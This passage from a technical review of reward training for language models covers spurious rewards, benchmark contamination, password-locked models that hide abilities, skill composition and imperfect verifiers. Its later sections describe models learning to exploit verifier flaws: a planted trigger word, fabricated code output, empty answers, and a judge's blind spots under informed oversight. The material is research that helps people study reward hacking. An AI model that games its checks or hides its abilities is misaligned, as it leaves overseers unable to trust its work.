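| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Some models improved at mathematics when they were rewarded at random. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, however, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. A later paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), varied the amount of prior training instead of the model family. Early versions of a model barely improved with any reward, while later versions improved with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only after further training.

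Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. About 61% of its solutions with code were right, compared with roughly a third of the others. All the uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Starting each solution with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence made Llama models much less accurate, because they weren't good at reasoning in code.

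Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code writing under random rewards to a feature of GRPO called clipping. GRPO may use one batch of samples for several updates, and clipping stops pushing a token's probability in one direction once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases, so on average random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains across runs.

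Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

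### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, give strong evidence for a simpler explanation, that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pre-training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

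Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eventually beyond what they took to be the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

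Memorisation probably isn't the full explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on common benchmark problems when the numbers in them changed, which recalling an answer can't explain. The arithmetic test also differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. The model may have no better strategy to switch to on that test, such as reasoning in code. But on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the uninformative and weak rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. This suggests that old test problems made the effect look much larger than it was.

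Some of the apparent gain came from the choice of prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format sharply reduced the base model's accuracy. Without that format, the base model did about as well as the model after reward training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that researchers who claim reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

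Memorised answers matter for pass@k too, because they could make a base model appear able to solve problems that it only remembers. Contamination is unlikely to explain the results on Minerva, though. Given the first 60% of each problem, the two 7B Qwen base models that Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's problems, but 13% and 20% of those in AIME 2024. AIME 2024 is therefore weaker evidence about what Qwen's base models can work out for themselves.

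### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer what the base model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They therefore knew the ability was there and could test whether training without the password would bring it back.

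A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the ability fully. Demonstrations of one task could also restore other abilities, including some locked behind a different password. Reinforcement learning still often worked when there were no demonstrations, only a way to score answers. Reward alone can therefore bring out an ability that ordinary prompts don't show.

This fits the earlier comparison of demonstrations and rewards. A locked model that imitates a weaker one will usually still solve some problems, so there are some successes to reward. A model that explores selectively during training can make reward less effective at eliciting its abilities, because reward acts on the outputs the model samples.

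The main limitation is that the researchers created the lock through fine-tuning, which may make it easier to undo than a weakness that arises during pre-training. The experiments show that large gains from a little training can come from elicitation, but not that all such gains do.

### What pass@k can settle

Pass@k is a good test of whether a model "cannot produce" an answer in the sense that the answer is too improbable to appear in any practical number of samples. If a base model solves a problem by sound reasoning within 1,000 attempts, someone who can generate and check 1,000 attempts can get that solution. For a user who makes only one attempt, a rise in the success rate from 12% to 96% is still a large practical change.

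Failure is harder to interpret. If a model fails n independent attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. For 8,192 attempts, that bound is about 0.04%. The true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, and only the first would likely produce successes during an ordinary training run. The bound also applies only to the prompt, temperature and sampling rule used in the test.

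For this reason, pass@k can't settle whether a model has an ability it doesn't show. A password-locked model may fail repeatedly at a task it can do with the password, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B became much more accurate when its solutions began with a sentence about Python. Lucky guesses and memorised answers can also raise pass@k when the model lacks the ability researchers want to measure.

When a trained model stops solving a problem that its base model could solve, it may have lost the ability or only stopped showing it. Another prompt or a few demonstrations might bring the answer back. Pass@k evidence supports the claim that common forms of reward training make existing successes more reliable and often make rare ones harder to sample, but it can't establish that a trained model's abilities are a subset of its base model's.

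## Ways reward training reaches outputs the base model did not sample

Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 99%, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The trained model then often solves a problem that the base model almost never solved, even though training never rewarded a 100-step solution.

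Training directly on the 100-step problem would have been far slower. With GRPO in groups of eight attempts, about one group in 4,700 would contain a success. On 10-step problems, the same model succeeds 35% of the time, and 97% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. A pass-or-fail result also gives more information when it is harder to predict. An attempt at a 10-step problem gives about 0.93 bits, which is close to the one bit of a fair coin toss and about 2,100 times as much as an attempt at the 100-step problem gives.

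This calculation assumes that the long problem needs only steps that the short problems train. If one step needs an idea that the model produces once in a million attempts, raising the success rate on each of the other 99 steps to 99% leaves the chance of solving the whole problem at about four in ten million. The calculation also assumes that a model that can do each step can combine them, which is often false.

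### From easy problems to hard ones

A curriculum chooses training problems to suit what the model can currently do. Cai and colleagues built one around each model's own failures. They ran three rounds, each with the following steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the procedure sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success took. Problems that the model never solved form a separate group.
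2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or never, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems that includes hard ones, but also enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

They tested five models of 7B or 8B parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a problem on all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these and newly failed 38 others. In Wu, Xuan and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, losses outnumbered gains. The counts for individual models don't all match the paper's pass@256 scores, although the totals roughly agree.

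It is less clear that these problems were beyond the starting models. Failing a problem 256 times shows only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models solved only 15% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, even though it had already learned to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. The prompt, answer format or length limit may have hidden part of its ability.

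The training records also suggest that much of the improvement may be elicitation. In its first round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imitated 25 teacher solutions and then practised only on the 113 problems it had never solved. Afterwards, it solved 1,070 of the 1,948 training problems on the first attempt, up from 141. Learning 113 hard problems is unlikely to teach the mathematics needed for more than 900 others. A better answer format or a habit of reasoning for longer would explain the gain more easily.

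### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task for which they knew exactly what the model had learned. They wrote 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. One removes repeated neighbouring characters, and another puts each character in angle quotes. Applied in that order, these two turn "aab" into «a»«b», but in the opposite order they give «a»«a»«b».

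In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote solutions for single functions with their definitions in the prompt. The researchers then trained the model on its correct solutions without the definitions, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they used GRPO to train it on pairs of functions, rewarding correct final strings. They tested it on combinations of functions that it had not seen in that stage.

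Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model was trained only on pairs. A version rewarded only on single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to pairs also improved accuracy on longer chains only a little.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training on string functions alone, a model that already knew Countdown's basic operations solved 35% of problems that required combining three of them.

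The starting model rarely produced the composed outputs, but with a 5% success rate, repeated sampling would easily find them. But Yuan and colleagues also report large gains in pass@k on harder chains, where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero. They suggest that studies showing crossing curves mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so the models could earn reward without learning a new skill.

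The trained model is still far from combining functions perfectly. It solves 30% of three-function chains, but would solve 73% if it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes. Keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill, which the 100-step calculation leaves out.

Practice on combined skills also mattered in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, reward training on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

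*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining them in pairs, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After reward training on these pairs, a 4B model solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both models could already solve many of the chains, so the result is better evidence of increased reliability than of a new ability.

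The form of the combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b + (c × d)) leans to the right because each operation contains the next one on its right. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, then solved problems with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training. Trees that lean to the right remained difficult, even at the same depth.

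### How much the model needs to know first

*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. It uses chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reward training on chains of three to five problems helped greatly if earlier fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, but not at all if the fine-tuning had covered only separate problems.

The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved before reward training. Chains of three to five parts are harder, and a model that never completes one earns no reward. The two-part examples may have made the first successes possible.

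Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes this idea into a diagnosis to carry out before training. It measures how often the base model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step when someone poses that step alone. There are three main cases:

| Complete solutions | Separate steps | What Qu recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of sampling | Reliable | Ordinary reward training, which makes the solutions more common |
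| Rare or never seen | Reliable | Reward training if some attempts succeed, otherwise examples of composition, easier problems or partial credit |
| Rare or never seen | Unreliable | Teaching the missing steps first |

In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some models performed every step reliably but did not improve with reward training, because they never sampled a complete solution during it. Training them on a modest number of examples that combined the steps led to occasional successes, and reward training then produced large gains.

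Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) studied the same question by controlling every stage of a model's training. As Qu summarises their results, reward training helped most on tasks near the limit of what the model could already do. The gains generalised substantially better when part of a fixed amount of computing went to mid-training, a stage of further training on selected text before reinforcement learning.

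Sampling arithmetic gives a rough guide to how much prior exposure is needed, though these results don't establish one minimum for every task. A run that visits each prompt 100 times in groups of eight draws 800 samples per prompt. With a success rate of 0.4%, it has about a 96% chance of at least one success on that prompt. At 0.001%, the chance is under 1%. Prior training therefore needs to make complete solutions likely enough to appear within the sampling budget, but they can still be rare.

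Earlier training also affects which strategies can develop. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. Since they knew all the pre-training data and could check every rewrite, they could tell when the model used a new procedure.

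Reward training first made the model more reliable at single rewrites. The model then began to compress several rewrites into one valid step, either by merging a sequence or by carrying out independent rewrites together. It later solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. The new strategies appeared only when pre-training had organised the simple rules into procedures that the model could later compress.

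This result is stronger evidence for new procedures than a change in accuracy on a public benchmark, because memorised answers can't explain it. But the rules form a small artificial system in which a checker can recognise every valid shortcut, so the result doesn't show how often reward training finds comparable shortcuts in ordinary mathematics.

### Partial credit before full reward

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested reward training on problems the base model had never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players sort robots that carry coloured tape. The model writes a program in a notation the researchers invented. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colours and reject all others.

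Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Its 12,800 failures on the 100 test problems would put its average success rate below about 0.02%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, so Sun and colleagues divided the training into two stages.

The first stage rewarded each program for the share of unit tests it passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. Partial credit is easy to earn without solving the puzzle, since a program that accepts every tape passes every test where the right answer is "accept".

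The second stage rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all the problems. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period of training with no apparent progress. The delay resembles the slow start of the earlier two-output model.

Partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate enough for the model to solve a problem occasionally. Each training step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than half of the steps would include at least one complete success, which is enough for a pass-or-fail reward to begin working.

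Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but only if those problems trained the right kind of step. Sun and colleagues trained two models on basic puzzles and then gave each a different family of intermediate puzzles, with the two families about equally hard. One family asked for programs that match patterns of colours, and the model trained on it went on to solve nearly all of the target problems. The other asked for programs that treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers, and the model trained on it made little progress.

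The two-stage method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off without a single complete success. The rise from 0% to 100% on the easier family is also a narrower result than it seems. Some early failures may have come from misusing notation that was new to the model, and the problems all call for much the same strategy, so one discovery could help on hundreds of prompts.

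In a separate test, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or gravity. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills in new ways, compared with almost none before training. Unlike the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, it did not need to practise combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can often join two existing parts without a new reasoning step.

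Performance fell as the problems became less like those in the training set. The trained model solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems, but fewer than 10% of the hardest. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with unusual starting conditions, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly. These problems require a different idea rather than more reliable use of familiar ones. *OMEGA* also found almost no improvement when a problem required a new strategy.

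### Examples and hints that training later withdraws

A designer can also help a model reach its first successes and then remove the help. Phan and colleagues did this with parts of reference solutions. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues instead added two worked examples of other problems to some training prompts. Each prompt had a 50% chance of including examples at the start of training, and that chance fell steadily to zero by the end. The model got no examples when tested.

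Their most practical test used Q, a programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The starting model had received extra pre-training on Q, but it solved none of the 136 test problems in five runs with one attempt per problem. This is much weaker evidence of inability than 128 failed attempts per problem. Only 3% of its programs were valid Q, which suggests that many failures came from the language's unusual syntax.

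Ordinary GRPO raised the share of valid programs to 89%, but the model solved only 5% of the problems. When training included worked examples, the model wrote slightly fewer valid programs but solved 26%. The examples seem to have helped it use the language, not just write code that runs. Both versions also received partial credit for passing some tests.

When Agashe and colleagues used a different policy-gradient method, RLOO, the examples improved results on three of five kinds of puzzle and worsened them on two. On a task that requires a sequence of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

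Worked examples often come from people or a stronger model. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on either by training two copies of the same model. One copy learns to divide a problem into simpler questions. It earns a reward if a solver that sees those questions answers the original problem correctly at least once in several attempts.

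The other copy learns to solve problems. When it fails a problem on most attempts, it tries again with the simpler questions as hints. It then trains on its correct solutions with the hints removed from the prompt, so that it learns to solve the problem without them. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that detailed hints improved pass@1 more, while broad hints improved pass@k more. The method still needs a first success, because if the solver fails with every set of questions, the copy that writes them also receives no reward.

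### Separating the help from the reward

To credit a reward with an improvement, researchers need to know what the help would have achieved alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides one such comparison, using chains of four string functions. It first trains a model on composed examples and then applies reward training. This table places it beside three cases from Sun and colleagues and Agashe and colleagues:

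| Task | Kind of help | Help alone | Reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of four string functions | Training on composed examples | about 40% | under 3% | about 50% |
| Colour-pattern puzzles | Partial credit | under 1% | about 0% | about 100% |
| Programs in Q | Worked examples | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26.3% |
| Sorting words (Qwen2.5-3B) | Worked examples | 8.7% | 53.3% | 75.7% |

In the last two rows, "help alone" means putting examples in the prompt without training the model.

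Most of the improvement on string chains came from the composed examples, while reward training added about ten points. On the colour-pattern puzzles, neither form of reward worked alone. On the Q programs, combining examples with reward training did much better than the separate results would suggest, because the examples made early successes more common and reward training made them reliable. This makes it hard to attribute the gain to either one.

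Cai and colleagues don't report a run that used the teacher's solutions without reward training, or one that used the curriculum without the solutions. Each model saw between 60 and 103 solutions over the three rounds, which is very few for imitation training. But Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues showed that a few demonstrations can restore a hidden ability, so these solutions could still account for much of the gain.

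### Longer runs and bonuses for new answers

Longer training gives rare successes more chances to appear. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 400 steps into their second stage, they would have concluded that their method had failed. The ProRL project tested longer training on a broad mixture of tasks. Sun and colleagues cite its results on two-dimensional letter puzzles as evidence that reward training can expand the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where the base model does poorly.

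Longer training can also remove rare answers, and in Wu, Xuan and colleagues' tests, ProRL newly failed more problems than it newly solved. Sun and colleagues point out that training on a broad mixture of tasks also makes the gains hard to explain, because practice on one task may cause progress on another. They add that a mixture spreads attempts over many problems, so the model may rarely get enough attempts at a hard one to solve it.

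Another approach is to reward the model for trying something new. A simple exploration bonus adds c/√n to the reward for an answer that has appeared n times, where c is a small constant. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and seven are 12 and one is 15. With ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from this group. With the bonus, each 12 gets 0.38c and the 15 gets c.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels c. The answer 15 gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get in a group of eight. Even a tiny bonus can therefore have a strong effect when every answer is wrong. When the group also contains a correct answer, the ordinary reward mostly determines the advantages if c is small.

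The bonus moves the model away from repeated mistakes but doesn't indicate which new answer is right. It can work well if there are only a few plausible answers, but it would barely help with the hidden 40-digit string. On AIME, it could also encourage lucky guessing. Longer outputs are also harder to handle, because two proofs can make the same mistake in different words.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest case of reward leading from random play to superhuman play. It learned Go, chess and shogi, starting with the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights. In a blog post about their string experiments, Yuan and colleagues call it probably the most famous example of a model that learned new strategies from scratch.

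For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. Before each move, the program examines hundreds of possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, but also tries moves that it has explored less.
2. It picks a move according to how often the search visited each one, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
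3. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the result of the game.

The search improves on the network's initial move probabilities. Suppose the network gives a winning move a probability of 1%. If the search finds that the move leads to checkmate, it may spend 80% of its visits on that move, and training then pushes the network's probability towards 80%. This works like a demonstration, which can raise the probability of a rare output much faster than reward alone. The program can produce its own demonstrations because it can look ahead and the rules determine who has won.

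Self-play also keeps the difficulty at a useful level. Two random players are evenly matched, so even the first games produce both wins and losses. As the network improves, so does its opponent, and each side continues to win about half of the games that aren't drawn. The reward therefore stays close to its most informative throughout training, without anyone arranging problems from easy to hard.

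At the start of training, AlphaZero was unlikely to produce most of its later play. A random player that chooses among 200 moves on each of 100 turns has about a 1 in 10²³⁰ chance of making any particular sequence of moves. AlphaZero learned from weak games which positions tended to lead to wins, and applied those lessons to positions it had never seen, so it could learn to play a superhuman game without first sampling one.

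Language tasks lack several of these advantages. A mathematics problem doesn't become easier when the model is weak, so a model that writes random text would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training has to supply the early ability that AlphaZero gained from games between weak players. One copy of a model can set problems for another, but the answers still need a reliable check.

Search is also harder in language. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and many different texts express the same idea. Judging a half-finished proof may be as hard as completing it. Programs and formal proofs come closest to AlphaZero's conditions because software can check the final result exactly, but the model still has no opponent that automatically matches its strength.

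### Solutions to open mathematical problems

An open problem has no known published solution, so a correct solution from a commercial AI system is good evidence that the system did more than recall one. It may still have combined known methods, as human mathematicians often do. The result also doesn't show whether the system needed reward training to find the solution.

To find out whether reward training was needed to find a proof, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, the same number of attempts and an equally good verifier. The number of attempts matters because a system that makes and checks thousands of them may find a rare proof without reward training.

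Developers of the strongest commercial systems usually don't publish their base models or full training data. Their training can combine further pre-training, worked solutions and several kinds of reward, and the finished system may also use search, software tools or human guidance. The experiments on small models could remove one component at a time. Without similar comparisons for a commercial system, outsiders can't tell how much reward training contributed to a new proof.

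## Rewards from judges that err or know less than the model

The verifiers discussed so far have mostly been right. When a verifier errs, training moves the model towards the outputs the verifier accepts, A(x), instead of the correct outputs, S(x). This matters most when correct outputs are rare, because wrongly accepted outputs can easily outnumber them even if the verifier accepts only a small share of wrong outputs.

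### When most rewarded outputs are wrong

Suppose one output in 10,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. A million outputs include 100 correct ones, of which the verifier accepts 90. It also accepts 9,999 of the 999,900 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of the rewarded outputs are correct, even though the verifier gives the right verdict 99% of the time.

If a verifier accepts a fraction *a* of correct outputs and a fraction *b* of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted outputs multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *a*/*b*, as with the GV-gap. For a model with success rate *p*, the odds become *ap* to *b*(1 − *p*).

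At least half of the accepted outputs are correct only if *b* is at most *a*p/(1 − p), which is roughly *a*p when p is small. For 90% to be correct, *b* must be nine times smaller still. The false-acceptance rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate. This table shows the effect for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs:

| Model's success rate | Share correct if *b* is 1% | Largest *b* for 90% to be correct |
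|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

False rejections matter much less. If the verifier in the last row accepted only 45% of correct outputs, the share would halve, whereas cutting *b* from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share to 47%. A verifier that works well on problems the model often solves can therefore be nearly useless for identifying its rarest successes.

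### Resampling until the tests pass

This problem can arise even when no model is being trained. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied users who sample programs until one passes its unit tests. More samples make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing program is correct, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many samples the user draws.

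They used HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They selected programs using the original tests, then checked them against much larger hidden test suites. Programs from weaker models passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones more often than programs from stronger models. For some weak models, even the accuracy ceiling was below what OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved with a single sample.

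Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm a wrong program does. If that harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, a passing program is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and passing programs for hard problems are more often wrong. The best number of attempts was therefore often below ten, even without counting the compute used for sampling. The models date from 2024 and the measured ceilings are out of date, but the same reasoning applies to any verifier that accepts wrong outputs.

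### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Training changes what the model produces next, so the pattern of the verifier's mistakes can matter more than their number. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random mistakes, where every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance. In their model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on

J = *a* − *b*

Training improves the model if J is positive and makes it worse if J is negative. If J is zero, the reward gives no direction. In an experiment that used artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3B Qwen model to write Python, the switch from improvement to decline also came at J = 0.

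In the one-in-10,000 example, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.01, so J is 0.89. Training therefore favours correct outputs on average, even though they receive fewer than 1% of the rewards. The false rewards are spread across so many wrong outputs that no particular one benefits. The false-acceptance rule must hold before an accepted output can be trusted, but training can move the model in the right direction even when it doesn't hold.

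Random errors do slow learning. In Rad and colleagues' equation, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here, false rewards raise that standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1, which makes early progress about 11 times slower than with a perfect verifier. Small groups also make the signal very noisy. With eight samples per group, about one group in 13 contains a rewarded wrong output, but only about one in 1,400 contains a rewarded correct one.

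A developer who knows how often a verifier rejects correct outputs and accepts wrong ones can correct for its random mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward *r* with (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the average reward the verifier gives correct outputs and *b* is the average it gives wrong ones. The new reward averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change, so they apply it after that step. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an output is correct, which is often false.

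Suppose all the false acceptances come from one wrong output, which the verifier always accepts and the model produces 1% of the time. The verifier's error rates are unchanged. But by the softmax formula given earlier, this output's score now rises about 111 times as fast as the correct output's, and training soon makes it the model's usual answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With a verifier that made no errors, the models' accuracy reached 85.6%, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers*. It levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

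A model can put "Certainly" in front of a sound solution, but to use "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that a common phrase was most damaging if the base model's answers containing it were usually worse than its other answers. If such a phrase was rare, it tended to disappear during training before the model learned to exploit it.

The initial error rate could also be misleading. One faulty verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting only those on one side, such as answers that were too high, halved the range of wrong answers rewarded, but the results were worse, and the model learned to err consistently in one direction.

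Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model instead repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognised its answers as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses, even when no one has added them deliberately. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

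Some repeatable errors do little damage, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B model on MBPP tasks with the original tests, about three per task, and another copy with about 100 extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points. Nearly half of the suspect programs that earned rewards were wrong.

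The rate of false rewards stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. These programs looked like real attempts at the task that happened to pass, so there may have been no common trick for the model to learn. Zhang used models of at most 1.5B parameters and trained them for 400 steps, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

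### How often real verifiers are wrong

Audits have found serious flaws in widely used tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which also uses programming tasks from real software projects.

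In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while experienced software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected good work. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An audit covered by *Checking the Checkers* searched more aggressively for false acceptances, using an automated attacker. It found a patch known to be wrong that still passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym,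 another collection of coding tasks. These audits found flaws that a model could exploit, but they didn't test which ones models learn to exploit in training.

Mathematics checkers that follow fixed rules tend to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a model with a 10% success rate were trained with the language model as its checker, only about 22% of its rewarded answers would be correct.

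A verifier's accuracy can also fall on the hardest problems, where a rare success would be most valuable. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the models it judged became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

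### When the model knows more than the judge

A judge can be more capable than the model and still lack information that the model has. Christiano's example is a model that has to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The model needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the judge may have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying.

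The problem of rewarding a model well in this situation is known as informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* says that the judge's reward B(y) should be an "efficient estimate" of the output's true value U(y) relative to the model. "Efficient" here has nothing to do with computing time. It means that the model can't predict the judge's errors from anything it knows, including how it produced y. In symbols, if K is everything the model knows, then

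E[B(y) | K] = E[U(y) | K]

for every output y that the model might choose. The output with the highest expected reward is then also the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose an original picture is worth 1 and a copy is worth 0. The judge sees a polished picture, knows that 80% of such pictures are original, and gives it a reward of 0.8, which is right on average given what the judge knows. But a model that copied the picture knows it is worth 0, so the model can fully predict the judge's error. If the model's own drawings are less polished and get 0.7, training will favour copying.

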